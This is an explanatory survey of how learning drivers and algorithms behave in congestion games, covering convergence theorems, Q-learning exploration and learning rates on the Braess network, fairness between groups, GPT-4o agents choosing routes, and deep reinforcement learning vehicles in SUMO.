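The step size η sets how strongly one day's travel times affect the route probabilities. If two routes start out equally likely, η = 0.1, and one is five minutes slower every day, the slower route's probability drops to 38% after one day and 27% after two, and it keeps falling. A logit driver who averages past travel times would keep choosing the slower route with the same probability, because the average gap stays at five minutes.

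Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, proved that the daily traffic converges to the set of user equilibria if the steps shrink towards zero but still add up to infinity, as steps of 1/n on day n do. As the steps get smaller, the learners follow a smooth path along which the potential never rises. The theorem assumes a continuum of drivers in which everyone with the same origin and destination starts with the same route probabilities. It also assumes that drivers learn the times on all their routes every day. Krichene and colleagues consider this second assumption reasonable for road traffic because agencies and online services publish delays.

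When the step size shrinks as 1/n, the bound on average regret after T days falls slowly, like 1/log T, so going from 1,000 days to a million only halves it.

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) keeps the step size constant by replacing the factor exp(−ηt) with 1 − ηt, which is almost the same when ηt is small. The expected potential then falls every day until the drivers' route probabilities stop changing. This holds for any finite number of drivers, even if each has a different step size, as long as the factor stays positive. If the rest points are isolated and every route starts with a positive probability, the drivers end at an equilibrium. This rule also requires each driver to know the expected time on every route, given the probabilities with which all the others choose.

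An equilibrium reached this way can be mixed, with drivers still choosing routes at random. But according to *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016), Kleinberg and colleagues proved that multiplicative updates with small steps converge to equilibria that are pure with probability 1 when the cost of each link is drawn at random.

#### Drivers who see only their own trip

Most learners in route-choice experiments find out only how long their own trip took. Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010) analysed this case for a finite number of drivers in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*. In their model, each driver updates only the estimate for the route they took, using the same formula as Q-learning, and chooses routes by the logit rule. The learning rate shrinks with each round n, for example as 1/n.

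They proved that the estimates converge with probability 1 if the drivers' choices are noisy enough that a shift in everyone's estimates produces a smaller shift in the actual expected times. In the two-route example, suppose every driver's estimates move by one minute, up for one route and down for the other. Each probability then changes by at most θ/2, where θ is the sensitivity to time, and the expected time on the main road changes by at most 0.2 × 99 × θ/2, or 9.9θ minutes. That is less than a minute only if θ is below about 0.1. At θ = 0.1, a driver who knows that a route is five minutes slower still takes it on 38% of days.

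The estimate for Ann Arbor commuters was 0.39, well outside this range. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still converge. Cominetti and colleagues also prove local convergence for identical drivers under a weaker condition. When their process converges, the drivers reach the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs include a reward for choosing randomly.

In a congestion game, there is a way to drop the demand for so much noise. Suppose all of a driver's estimates move towards the current expected times at the same speed, and the learning rate is close to zero. Researchers call this smooth Q-learning. The logit rule implies that the probability of a route then rises whenever

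t(a) + (1/θ) ln p(a)

is below the driver's average of that quantity over all routes. Now take the expected potential and subtract 1/θ times the entropy of each driver's choice, a measure of randomness that is highest when all routes are equally likely. Every such change in the probabilities lowers this smoothed potential. It stops falling only when the quantity above is equal on all routes, which is the logit equilibrium. The argument works for any θ. It fails for an ordinary Q-learner, whose estimate for a rarely used route moves much more slowly than the one for the favourite. Dividing each update by the probability of the chosen route would restore equal speeds on average, at the price of very large jumps after rare trips.

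*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* goes further for drivers who observe only their own costs. Its algorithm combines gradient descent with a custom exploration scheme. A driver who uses it has vanishing average regret whatever the others do, and if all drivers use it, they approach a Nash equilibrium. The bound on total regret after T days grows as T^(4/5), so halving the bound on average regret takes 32 times as many days.

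### When the steps are too large

All but one of the guarantees for drivers who move at the same time require either small or shrinking steps, or vanishing regret, which is usually an equivalent condition. An example with two identical roads shows why. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road, and let the travel times on the two roads be x and 1 − x. The even split is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.

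Every driver uses multiplicative weights with the same constant η and the same starting probability, so x is also each driver's probability of taking the first road. Dividing the update for the first road by the update for the second gives the new odds:

x′/(1 − x′) = x/(1 − x) · exp(−η(2x − 1))

Let ℓ be the logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). It is zero at the even split, and 2x − 1 equals tanh(ℓ/2). Taking logarithms on both sides turns the rule into

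ℓ ← ℓ − η tanh(ℓ/2)

Near the even split, tanh(ℓ/2) is about ℓ/2, so each day's update multiplies ℓ by about 1 − η/2. If η is below 2, the imbalance shrinks steadily. Between 2 and 4, the drivers overshoot to the other road each day, but by less each time. Above 4, each overshoot near the even split leaves a larger imbalance than the day before.

The table starts with 70% of drivers on the first road and shows the percentage on each later day.

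| Day | η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 61 | 41 | 24 |
| 2 | 56 | 54 | 81 |
| 3 | 53 | 48 | 16 |
| 4 | 51 | 51 | 85 |
| in the long run | 50 | 50 | 14 and 86 in turn |

The swings don't grow forever because tanh never exceeds 1, which limits the daily change in ℓ to η. They settle at the value where one step turns ℓ into −ℓ, which happens when 2ℓ = η tanh(ℓ/2). For η = 5, ℓ ends up alternating between 1.78 and −1.78.

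Palaiopanos and colleagues obtained exactly the η = 5 case from a game with only two drivers, where each driver's delay is half the number of drivers on the chosen road. If both drivers start with the same probability of choosing a given road, then from almost every such starting point that probability ends up alternating between 14% and 86%. Both drivers shift toward the same road, tend to meet there, and shift back together. With the linear version of the rule and the same learning rate, they settle at 50%.

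They then made the second road take 1.4 times as long as the first and raised the learning rate. This game has a cycle of length three. A theorem by Li and Yorke implies that it also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points from which the drivers never settle into any cycle. Pairs of these starting points lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. Mathematicians call this Li–Yorke chaos.

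The learning rates in these two games are extreme. In the first, a road with a cost of 1 loses 99.995% of its weight in one day. These two games alone would not show that chaos matters in practice.

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) showed that heavy traffic has the same effect as a high learning rate. In its model, the cost of a road grows with the number of drivers on it, and doubling the total demand doubles every difference in cost between the roads. Drivers react to that difference multiplied by their learning rate, and only the product matters. If each of two roads costs half a unit per driver and the learning rate is 0.01, the even split becomes unstable above 796 drivers. No constant learning rate keeps the split stable at every level of demand.

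The same calculation applies to the main road and the bypass. Suppose a share b of the drivers takes the main road at equilibrium, and the difference in travel time between the roads grows by D as the share on the main road goes from 0 to 1. The equilibrium is unstable when ηD is greater than 2/(b(1 − b)). With 100 drivers, b is 0.6 and D is 20 minutes, so the limit for η is 0.42 per minute. With 200 drivers on the same roads, b is 0.3 and D is 40 minutes, so the limit drops to 0.24 per minute.

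This depends on road capacity staying fixed as the number of drivers grows. On the Braess network, costs depend on the share of drivers on a road, so going from 100 simulated drivers to 1,000 makes each driver a smaller part of the traffic but doesn't change the differences in cost.

If the equilibrium is an even split, higher demand produces only the two-day alternation. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for any uneven split, high enough demand causes chaos. In their example with 70% of drivers on one road at equilibrium, as demand rises, traffic first alternates between two states, then cycles through four, and then becomes chaotic. They extended the results to more than two routes, finite numbers of drivers, drivers who differ, and costs that rise more steeply.

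Throughout, the average traffic stays exactly at the equilibrium, so an experimenter who averaged the last thousand days of a chaotic run would report near-perfect convergence. Measuring regret would show that the daily traffic has not converged, because regret in this model is N times the average squared distance between the daily share and the equilibrium share.

The cycling also shows in travel costs. In the η = 5 cycle, the average trip costs 0.75, compared with 0.5 at the even split. This ratio of 1.5 exceeds the 4/3 limit for equilibria with linear costs and negligible drivers, and it approaches 2 as demand grows. Blum and colleagues proved that the 4/3 limit also holds for learners with no regret, whether or not they settle, but it doesn't apply to the cycling drivers because their regret never vanishes. Shrinking the steps would eventually reduce regret, but Chotibut and colleagues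 point out that the period of high costs can be arbitrarily long, and may never end if demand keeps growing.

### Q-learning with constant exploration, and neural networks

Q-learners in route-choice experiments usually keep α and the exploration rate constant so that they can respond if traffic changes, and none of these theorems covers that case.

| Guarantee | Where a Q-learner with constant α and exploration rate falls short |
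|---|---|
| Switching one at a time | Several drivers can switch on the same morning, on the basis of old travel times |
| No-regret learning | Nothing forces average regret towards zero |
| Multiplicative weights with shrinking steps | The driver sees one route a day, and the steps never shrink |
| Linear multiplicative weights | The driver sees one actual time, not the expected times on all routes |
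| Learning from one's own trips with logit choice | The steps never shrink, and the choice flips when two estimates cross |

The flip in the last row matters most. When estimates move by a tenth of a minute, a logit driver's route probabilities change slightly, but an ε-greedy driver with an exploration rate of 0.01 may go from taking the main road on 99.5% of days to taking it on 0.5%. If many drivers have similar estimates, they can all flip together, much like learners with a large η. Carissimo and colleagues found that some groups of Q-learners on the Braess network settle at equilibrium while others keep cycling.

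Local guarantees don't help much either. *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging* (2016) proves that drivers who use Hedge and start close enough to a strict equilibrium approach it exponentially fast, even when their information is noisy. In a strict equilibrium, every driver would lose time by switching. Neither equilibrium of the two-route example is strict. With 59 drivers on the main road, a bypass driver who switched would still take 22 minutes, and with 60, a main-road driver who switched would too. More generally, when many drivers share two roads, the loss from switching is at most the small delay that one car causes.

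A weaker statement does carry over. Blum and colleagues observe that if no-regret learners settle at all, they must settle at an equilibrium. The same reasoning works for Q-learners that keep exploring. Suppose that, apart from exploration, nobody has changed route for long enough that each driver's occasional trips on the other routes have brought the estimates for them close to the true times. This takes about 2,000 episodes in the earlier example. Each driver still prefers the current route, so nobody could save much by switching.

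This argument requires the drivers' choices to be steady, not just their estimates. Michailidis and colleagues warn that Q-values can settle without corresponding to a Nash equilibrium. With a small α, for instance, a driver's estimates for two routes can barely change and stay within a fraction of a minute of each other, while the driver keeps switching routes as one or the other looks slightly better.

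Neural networks weaken even this conditional argument. Unlike the entries of a Q-table, a network's estimates share parameters, so thousands of updates from the favourite route can shift the estimate for a route the vehicle rarely drives. The vehicle's choices may then be steady but wrong. The deviation test still works, because it depends only on the vehicles' choices and the simulator's travel times.

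## Setting exploration and learning rates for Q-learning drivers

No convergence theorem covers drivers who keep both their learning rate α and their exploration rate ε constant, so researchers have to simulate their behavior. The results depend heavily on α and ε. On the Braess network, where every driver's travel time is 2 at the user equilibrium and 1.5 at the even split, some settings keep the average travel time close to 2 and others bring it well below that.

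Cesare Carissimo's 2024 paper *Counter-intuitive Effects of Q-learning Exploration in a Congestion Dilemma* found that groups of 100 Q-learners with a small, constant exploration rate kept swinging between the equilibrium and better splits of traffic, and their average trip was faster than at equilibrium. An exploration rate of 0.01 gave the best results.

Carissimo and colleagues kept that rate and varied the learning rate, α. They simulated 100 drivers for 100,000 days and repeated each setting 40 times, because the starting estimates and exploration both involve chance. In one set of runs the starting estimates were random, and in another every driver initially preferred the cross route, so the traffic began at the equilibrium. Travel times depended on α in much the same way in both sets, so the cycles don't require special starting conditions. At 250 working days a year, 100,000 days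 is 400 years of commuting, so the results describe the learning rule's long-run behaviour better than what a commuter would experience.

### One cycle, step by step

On the Braess network, up costs more than cross by the share of drivers who take up, and the same holds for down. If 4 of 100 drivers take up, it costs 0.04 more than cross. When nearly everyone takes cross, all three routes therefore cost almost the same, and a small shift in traffic can change which one looks best.

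Suppose α is 0.7 and 92 drivers are on cross. Sixty of them remember a cost of 1.93 from their last trip on an outer route, which was up for half of them and down for the other half. On day 2, two more drivers move to cross. The last two columns show what the sixty drivers believe after each day's trip.

| Day | Drivers on up / cross / down | Cost on up or down | Cost on cross | Average cost | Estimate for cross | Estimate for the remembered outer route |
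|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 92 / 4 | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.92 | −1.920 | −1.930 |
| 2 | 3 / 94 / 3 | 1.97 | 1.94 | 1.94 | −1.934 | −1.930 |
| 3 | 33 / 34 / 33 | 1.67 | 1.34 | 1.56 | −1.934 | −1.748 |
| 4 | 33 / 34 / 33 | 1.67 | 1.34 | 1.56 | −1.934 | −1.693 |

After day 2, the sixty drivers estimate that cross is slightly worse than the outer route they remember, so they all leave it on the same morning. A driver who left alone would have received a reward of −1.97 and gone back. Because all sixty leave and split between up and down, they each receive −1.67, which makes leaving look like the right choice. The reward for cross has now risen to −1.34, but their estimate for it stays at −1.934 because they no longer drive there.

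The decay that follows is slow. With three routes and an exploration rate of 0.01, a driver on an outer route tries the cross route about once in 300 days, so among 66 such drivers, one tries it every four or five days. That trip costs 1.35, which raises the driver's estimate for the cross route to about −1.53, and the driver keeps using it. Switching saves that driver 0.32 and adds 0.01 to the cost of every other trip on the cross route and on the opposite outer route.

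As cross fills up, its travel time rises above the times that drivers remember for the outer routes. Drivers who return to an outer route alone find it slower than they remembered, correct their estimates and go back to cross. Many drivers then have outer-route estimates only slightly worse than the current travel time on cross. These estimates get closer together as traffic approaches the equilibrium, until a slightly slower morning on cross makes a large group leave it again.

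Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. It occurs among competing sellers, who undercut each other a little at a time until one raises its price sharply. To detect it in traffic, Carissimo and colleagues measured the share of days on which the average travel time rose or stayed level. A high share means that travel times worsen gradually and recover suddenly.

### Why unsettled traffic can be faster

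Let c be the share of drivers on cross, u the share on up and d the share on down. The average cost is then

2 − c(1 − c) − 2ud

Neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so the average travel time on this network never exceeds 2. All-cross is an equilibrium but also one of the worst states, so drivers who fail to settle there cannot raise the average. When the outer routes carry equal traffic, the formula simplifies to 1.5 + c²/2, so moving half of the drivers off cross lowers the average from 2 to 1.625.

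This makes the user equilibrium a weak benchmark. A hundred drivers who picked a route at random every day would have an average travel time of about 1.56, well below the equilibrium travel time, without learning anything. Evidence that Q-learners coordinate on the Braess network should therefore include a comparison with random choice.

The benefit also depends on the network. On two identical roads, any departure from an even split raises average travel time, as it did when drivers using multiplicative weights alternated between roads.

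### Why fast learners did best

Average travel time was lowest for learning rates between about 0.6 and 0.8. The cycles were shortest and most lopsided at around 0.6. At a learning rate of 0.01, the cycles were long, with flat stretches near the equilibrium.

The example suggests why. With α = 0.01, the second morning would have lowered the sixty drivers' estimate for cross only from −1.92 to −1.9202. The estimate would fall below −1.93 only after 69 such mornings, and drivers whose estimates differed slightly would reach that point on different days. They would leave a few at a time, find the outer routes no better, and come back. Leaving helps only when many drivers leave together, and a high learning rate makes them react to the same bad morning.

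A low learning rate also slows the decay. After the sudden shift, a driver with α = 0.01 who tried the cross route and received a reward of −1.35 would raise its estimate only from −1.934 to −1.928, and would return to the slower outer route. We can't tell from the mechanism alone which effect is larger, but slow learners had longer travel times in the simulations.

The simulations also don't show why the benefit fades above 0.8. It may fade because drivers then judge a route almost entirely by a single trip. Carissimo and colleagues call the exact values somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on the other settings, and claim only that faster learning tends to reduce average travel time. Their figures for cycle length are unreliable at the lowest learning rates. They detect cycles by counting sharp drops through the run's average travel time, which misses many cycles or counts noise when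 travel times are mostly far from that average. This problem doesn't affect the travel time results.

### Feedback on routes not taken

The cycles depend on out-of-date estimates, so the same researchers tested what happens when drivers also learn the costs of the routes they did not take. A second learning rate, β, sets how much weight this outside information gets:

Q(b) ← Q(b) + β(r(b) − Q(b)) for every route b that the driver did not take

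Here r(b) is the negative of route b's cost that day. With β = 0, drivers learn only from their own trips, as before. With β = α, they update all three estimates at the same rate every day.

In the second case the cycles disappear because each estimate is a weighted average of past costs, with the same weights for every route. Cross never costs more than up or down on the same day, so its average cost can't be higher either. Once the starting values have faded, every driver prefers cross or is indifferent, and the traffic goes to the equilibrium. In the example, the sixty drivers would have learned on day 3 that cross cost 1.34. Their estimate for it would have risen to −1.518, against −1.748 for the outer route, and they would all have gone back to cross the next morning.

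More feedback therefore made the average trip slower, even though using it was always the best choice for a single driver. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that a traffic authority might do well to limit how fast drivers learn about other routes. That advice fits networks whose equilibrium is much worse than the alternatives. On the two identical roads, such a limit would only delay drivers in finding the less crowded one.

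### Choosing a learning rate for yourself

A learning rate of α = 0.6 may be good for everyone without being the rate each driver would choose. Carissimo and colleagues model the choice of learning rate as a game played before the first trip. Each driver's designer picks a rate, aiming for the lowest average cost for that driver, and all the drivers then travel for 100,000 days. The simulations gave 99 drivers the same rate and varied the rate of the hundredth.

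When the other drivers use a learning rate of 0.6, the best reply is a rate of about 0.01, because no driver can do better on any given day than to take cross. A slow learner averages over roughly its last hundred trips on a route, so one bad morning doesn't drive it away from cross, and it benefits from the lighter traffic whenever the others leave. When the others all use rates below 0.05, traffic changes slowly and the best reply is a high rate, such as 0.5, which lets a driver notice a change before the others do.

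No learning rate or exploration rate is stable when all drivers share it, because a driver can always gain by using a different one. For example, when everyone else's exploration rate is 0.01, a driver does better by exploring more, since it rediscovers the cross route sooner, but exploring less is better when the others explore a lot.

The experiment measured the difference between the last driver's average cost and the population's, rather than how much that driver gained by changing its own rate. These two measures should be close, because one driver in 100 hardly affects the population average. The driver's best reply was still a low rate when the other drivers had different learning rates with a mean of 0.5.

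Carissimo and colleagues expect self-interested designers to end up with a mixture of high and low learning rates, and travel times little or no better than at the equilibrium. A fleet operator who controls every vehicle's learning rate could still set them all to 0.6. Independent owners face the same dilemma in choosing software settings that drivers face in choosing routes.

#### Whether this is collusion

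The study calls the faster outcome collusion, a term from research on pricing algorithms. Economists in that field use it for learning programs that all earn more than they would at the competitive equilibrium, and the cycling drivers meet that definition.

In ordinary usage, collusion also requires an understanding between the parties, and usually some way to punish those who break it. The Q-learners have neither. Their tables contain three numbers and nothing about other drivers, so they can't identify or punish a driver who goes back to cross. They stay on the outer routes because they wrongly estimate that cross is slow, and they leave as soon as they get better information, so "shared error" is a more accurate term for this behavior.

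Research on pricing supports the same conclusion. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in 2022 that high prices did not persist when the algorithms had basic knowledge of the market, such as that demand falls when prices rise. Abada and Lambin found in 2023 that the high prices disappeared when algorithms explored by choosing the equilibrium price instead of a random one.

Carissimo and colleagues partly accept the point but place the collusion among the designers. Selfish designers would not all choose the settings that produce strong cycles, so strong cycles could be evidence that the designers had agreed on those settings. But designers might also share a learning rate because they copied the same default from a software library, so cycles would be little more than a reason to investigate. Collusion among sellers also harms customers, whereas road users who happen to coordinate save time at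 nobody's expense.

### Constant or decaying exploration

Many experimenters let the exploration rate ε fall towards zero during training, so that the drivers end with fixed choices they can evaluate. If ε starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.1% a day, it reaches 0.01 after about 4,600 days. After that, a driver will make only ten more random choices on average, however long the run continues. A driver who keeps ε at 0.01 makes an average of a hundred every 10,000 days. The usual convergence guarantee for a single Q-learner requires trying every action infinitely often, so it would not apply under this kind of decay even if the traffic never changed. The drivers can therefore settle permanently on routes that aren't an equilibrium, just as drivers who never explore can avoid the main road for good after an early jam.

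*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) used groups of 100 to 900 drivers, with 40 runs per setting. The learning rate α was 0.1, and the exploration rate ε fell to zero over 10,000 days. Without outside help, the drivers ended up with faster trips than at the equilibrium but slower ones than at the optimum.

The main purpose of that experiment was to steer the drivers. Each driver received a signal every morning and kept a separate row of estimates for each possible signal. A central program that could read all the tables chose the signals, which determined the row each driver used that day and the estimate that was then updated. It could, for instance, choose a signal for which the driver's estimates currently favored up, or one for which they undervalued cross. These signals brought traffic close to the optimum, and the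 method worked better as the number of possible signals grew from 3 to 93. Random signals did worse than none, and a signal that never changes has no effect, because the driver then uses the same row every day. A real navigation service couldn't read its users' estimates so precisely, so the result shows what out-of-date estimates make possible in principle.

When drivers choose by a smooth rule such as logit, more exploration makes the route probabilities more even. *The Impact of Exploration on Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* proves that such learners end up near an equilibrium in any network game, where the network links players who affect each other's payoffs and need not consist of roads. More exploration brings them closer to the equilibrium, but in a broad class of games it also lowers their total payoff. In the Braess network, more exploration can't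 always lower the payoff, because the average travel time is 1.56 when drivers choose completely at random and 2 at the selfish equilibrium.

### Groups that learn at different speeds

Commuters are unlikely to share one learning rate. Michailidis and colleagues studied who benefits from a new link when some groups adapt faster than others. They simulated 200 travellers, half from each of two starting points, for 10,000 days with decaying exploration, and ran each setting 40 times. In the runs with unequal groups, the average learning rate was always 0.2, and the ratio between the groups' rates ranged from 5:1 to 1:5. At 5:1, the rates are about 0.33 and 0.07.

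The paper's first network is a Braess network with two origins. Each group has its own narrow road at the start of the up and cross routes, and both groups share the narrow road at the end of the cross and down routes. The paper's running text gives other link costs, but only the version described here reproduces its equilibrium table. At equilibrium, every trip costs 1.5 without the middle link and 2 with it, so neither group has an advantage.

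When the two groups learned equally fast, the average cost with the middle link settled between 1.5 and 2, and the difference between the groups fluctuated around zero. When one group learned faster, it had lower travel times throughout training and at the end. The price of learning, which compares total travel time during training with the optimum, hardly differed between the two cases. It sums all drivers' travel times, so it can't show whether one group gains at the other's expense.

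This seems to conflict with the parameter-choosing game, in which the slow learner did best. The experiments differ in several ways, including the size of the deviating group, but the exploration schedule may matter most. Once random picks become rare, a driver gets few chances to correct an old estimate. Ten trips remove 98% of the error in that estimate at a learning rate of 0.33, but only about half at 0.07. With constant exploration, the slow learner keeps getting chances to correct it.

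The second network is a simplified version of the Amsterdam metro. Travellers start in the west or the east of the city and go to the central station. The cost of each section of line rises with crowding, and a section with all 200 travellers on it costs twice as much as an empty one. The totals and group differences that Michailidis and colleagues report for the equilibrium imply these average costs per traveller:

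| Network | From the west | From the east | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line opened in 2018 | 62.0 | 35.0 | 48.5 |
| With the North–South line | 43.6 | 29.9 | 36.7 |
| With a possible West–Amstel line added | 35.5 | 31.0 | 33.2 |

The equilibrium is also the optimum in all three cases, so the price of anarchy is 1. Even so, the West–Amstel line would make eastern travellers' trips about one minute longer, because it would bring some of the crowding back to the section between Amstel and the centre. Western travellers would save about eight minutes.

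In the first two networks, total travel time eventually reached the optimum with both equal and unequal learning rates. With equal rates, this happened only after a long inefficient period, and extreme ratios delayed it by thousands of days. On the network with the North–South line, western travellers ended up with longer trips than at equilibrium whenever the eastern group learned faster. Once the West–Amstel line was added, some unequal ratios left total travel time permanently above the optimum.

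In the earlier paper *Understanding Fairness in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2025) varied exploration instead of the learning rate. They found that the group that explored less could end up with longer trips. They also added a link with zero travel time from one group's origin to the other's, which gave the first group three more routes. The link changes nothing at equilibrium, where everyone still takes cross and has a travel time of 2. Among learning travellers, however, such a link could still widen the gap between the groups.

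Both papers connect learning to income, citing evidence that wealthier people tolerate more risk and that residents of poorer neighbourhoods explore less in their daily activities. Nobody in these studies measured how fast richer and poorer commuters update their expected travel times, so the simulations show what would follow if the groups differed in this way.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest giving slower groups real-time travel information, which is nearly the opposite of the advice to limit feedback. On the metro network, where the equilibrium is also the optimum, better information should make trips faster and fairer. On the two-origin Braess network, it would probably close the gap by bringing everyone to a cost of 2.

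### What language-model agents do with more information

Large language models allow a different test of how information affects route choice. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o choose routes for 40 rounds. The model doesn't change between rounds, so an agent's only information about earlier rounds is the text it receives. Instead of setting a learning rate α, the experimenter chooses how to describe those rounds.

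The agents played two games from a 2009 laboratory experiment by Rapoport and colleagues with human participants. In the first, 18 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a travel cost of 210 plus 10 for every driver on it, so an even split gives everyone a travel cost of 300. The second game adds a bridge with no travel cost that lets drivers combine the two congested links. At equilibrium, all 18 drivers take the bridge and each has a travel cost of 360.

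The descriptions of the past varied in three ways. Agents saw either the full transcript of earlier rounds, including their own reasoning, or a short summary. They saw either their payoffs or their regret, meaning how much better the best route would have been that round. They also saw either only their own choices or everyone's. The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge.

| What the agents saw | Full transcript | Summary |
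|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The same model with the same goal therefore played either far from the equilibrium or almost exactly at it, depending on how the experimenters described the game's history. Regret had a strong effect in this game. Much like Q-learners' feedback on routes not taken, it shows an agent on an outer route that the bridge would have been faster. As on the Braess network, agents who used this information well ended up with slower trips.

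In the game without the bridge, better use of information made trips faster. The less popular route carried only about 15% of the agents in a typical round when they had full transcripts, and about 40% when they had summaries. With full transcripts, the two routes were used equally over many rounds, but the uneven splits within rounds gave an average travel time of at least 344, compared with 300 for an even split. Goodyear and colleagues read some of the agents' reasoning and observed, anecdotally, that those with full transcripts often considered only the latest round, as a Q-learner with a learning rate near 1 would.

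Under both multiplicative weights and a related method in which each driver learns only from their own trips, about 14 of 18 drivers took the bridge. Those figures depend on the chosen settings and on stopping after 40 rounds, so they don't show that language models learn routes better than the algorithms do.

The human participants put 14.8 drivers on the bridge on average. Agents came closest, with 15.9, when they saw a summary of their own choices and payoffs. But according to the instructions, which the researchers adapted from the original experiment, the human participants also learned how many drivers had chosen each route. Agents who received that information put only 10.9 drivers on the bridge with summaries and 4.7 with full transcripts. An experimenter who wants to use GPT-4o in place of commuters would have to give it different information from what the people had, and would need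 human data to choose that information.

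## Training deep-learning vehicles among human drivers

A Q-table with one entry per route ignores everything else a vehicle could observe, such as its departure time or how many cars have already left for the main road. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that uses these observations to estimate how good each route is. Researchers usually train these vehicles among simulated human drivers, because real autonomous vehicles will share the roads with people for years.

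### From human traffic to trained vehicles

Akman and colleagues run their URB experiments in phases. At first all drivers are simulated humans, who learn from day to day until the traffic settles. Their travel times become the baseline. Autonomous vehicles then replace some of the humans and take over their origins, destinations and departure times, so that any later change in travel time comes from route choices, not demand. The vehicles train for thousands of episodes. Finally, the experimenter switches off learning and exploration and measures travel times for some more days.

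Measurements from the last phase show how good the finished policies are, but leave out the delays the vehicles caused while learning. A study needs to report both if anyone might train vehicles on real roads.

The experimenter also has to decide whether the humans keep learning while the vehicles train. Holding them fixed makes the results easier to interpret, but it can produce gains that would not last. Suppose 40 of the 100 drivers in the earlier two-route example become autonomous. Of the 60 remaining humans, 36 take the main road and 24 the bypass. If an operator sends all 40 vehicles over the bypass, the main road takes only 17.2 minutes, and total travel time falls from 2,200 to about 2,027 minutes, close to the optimum of 2,020. But each of the 24 humans on the bypass could save more than four minutes by switching. Once they all switch, the main road has 60 drivers again, every trip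 takes 22 minutes, and total travel time returns to 2,200 minutes.

### The simulator

Most of these experiments use SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source program from the German Aerospace Center. It moves every car in time steps, usually of one second. A car's speed depends on the car ahead, the speed limit, traffic lights and right of way at the next junction. Queues can spill back through a junction and delay drivers on other roads, an effect that a cost function for a single link leaves out.

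RouteRL connects SUMO to standard reinforcement-learning software. Akman and colleagues wrote it in Python using existing libraries, including PettingZoo, a common interface for multi-agent environments, and TorchRL, a library of learning algorithms. The vehicles choose routes in order of departure, so later vehicles can respond to earlier choices (Psarou, 2026, *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). SUMO then simulates the trips and supplies the travel times.

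### The learning algorithms

Independent deep Q-learning, which papers abbreviate as IQL or IDQN, is the closest to the tables of the previous section. Each vehicle has its own network, which turns an observation o into an estimate Q(o, a) for every route a. After a trip with reward r, the algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

(r − Q(o, a))²

When the algorithm adjusts its estimates for one observation, its estimates for similar observations also change. The vehicle therefore needs fewer trips to learn if the same route is best in both situations, but is misled if it isn't. The algorithm also stores past trips in a memory and learns from random samples of them. When other vehicles are learning too, the memory fills up with travel times from days when those vehicles chose routes differently.

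Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns route probabilities directly. One network, the actor, gives the probability of each route. A second network, the critic, estimates what reward to expect. The difference between the actual reward and this expectation is the advantage A. PPO makes routes with a positive advantage more likely and others less likely, by maximizing

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A)

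Here ρ is the route's new probability divided by its probability when the vehicle made the trip, and "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c with the nearest end of that range. Suppose c is 0.2, a common value, and a vehicle that takes the short route half the time finishes a trip on it in 53 seconds instead of the expected 58. The advantage is 5, and the objective rises as the probability of the short route increases from 0.5 to 0.6, then stays flat, so any further increase in the probability requires new trips. These limited updates resemble the small steps that the convergence theorems require, although none of those theorems covers PPO.

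In independent PPO (IPPO), each vehicle runs PPO on its own. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the critic receives information from all the vehicles during training, while each actor still receives only its own observations. Suppose several vehicles on a priority road slow the short route to 65 seconds on a day when the long route takes 64. If an independent critic predicts 58 seconds, the short route gets an advantage of −7, as if choosing it had been a serious mistake. A critic with information about the traffic might predict 64.5 seconds, halfway between the two routes' times, which gives an advantage of only −0.5.

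Value decomposition networks (VDN) and QMIX learn a value for the whole group of vehicles. VDN adds up the vehicles' individual estimates. QMIX combines them with another neural network, constrained so that the group value never falls when one vehicle's estimate rises. If each vehicle picks the route it estimates to be best, their joint choice also has the highest estimated group value, which avoids a search through all the combinations of routes.

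That condition fits congestion badly. Suppose two vehicles choose between two identical roads, and the group scores 1 if they split up and 0 if they share a road. If vehicle 1's estimate for the left road is at least as high as for the right, QMIX must give left at least as high a joint value as right, whatever vehicle 2 does. But left is the worse choice when vehicle 2 is also on the left. QMIX can still learn a good fixed split, with vehicle 1 on the left and vehicle 2 on the right, but its values for some of the other combinations will be wrong. The difficulty is smaller if vehicle 2 leaves later and can see where vehicle 1 went.

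VDN and QMIX are designed for a reward that the whole group shares, so comparing QMIX with IPPO usually means comparing two rewards as well as two algorithms.

### Ten learners at a yield sign

The two-route yield network, with ten learning vehicles and twelve humans who always take the short route, is the simplest test of these methods. Before training, all 22 drivers took that route and the average trip lasted 53.1 seconds, which is the system optimum. The ten vehicles that replace human drivers start with no knowledge and must rediscover the route those drivers were already using.

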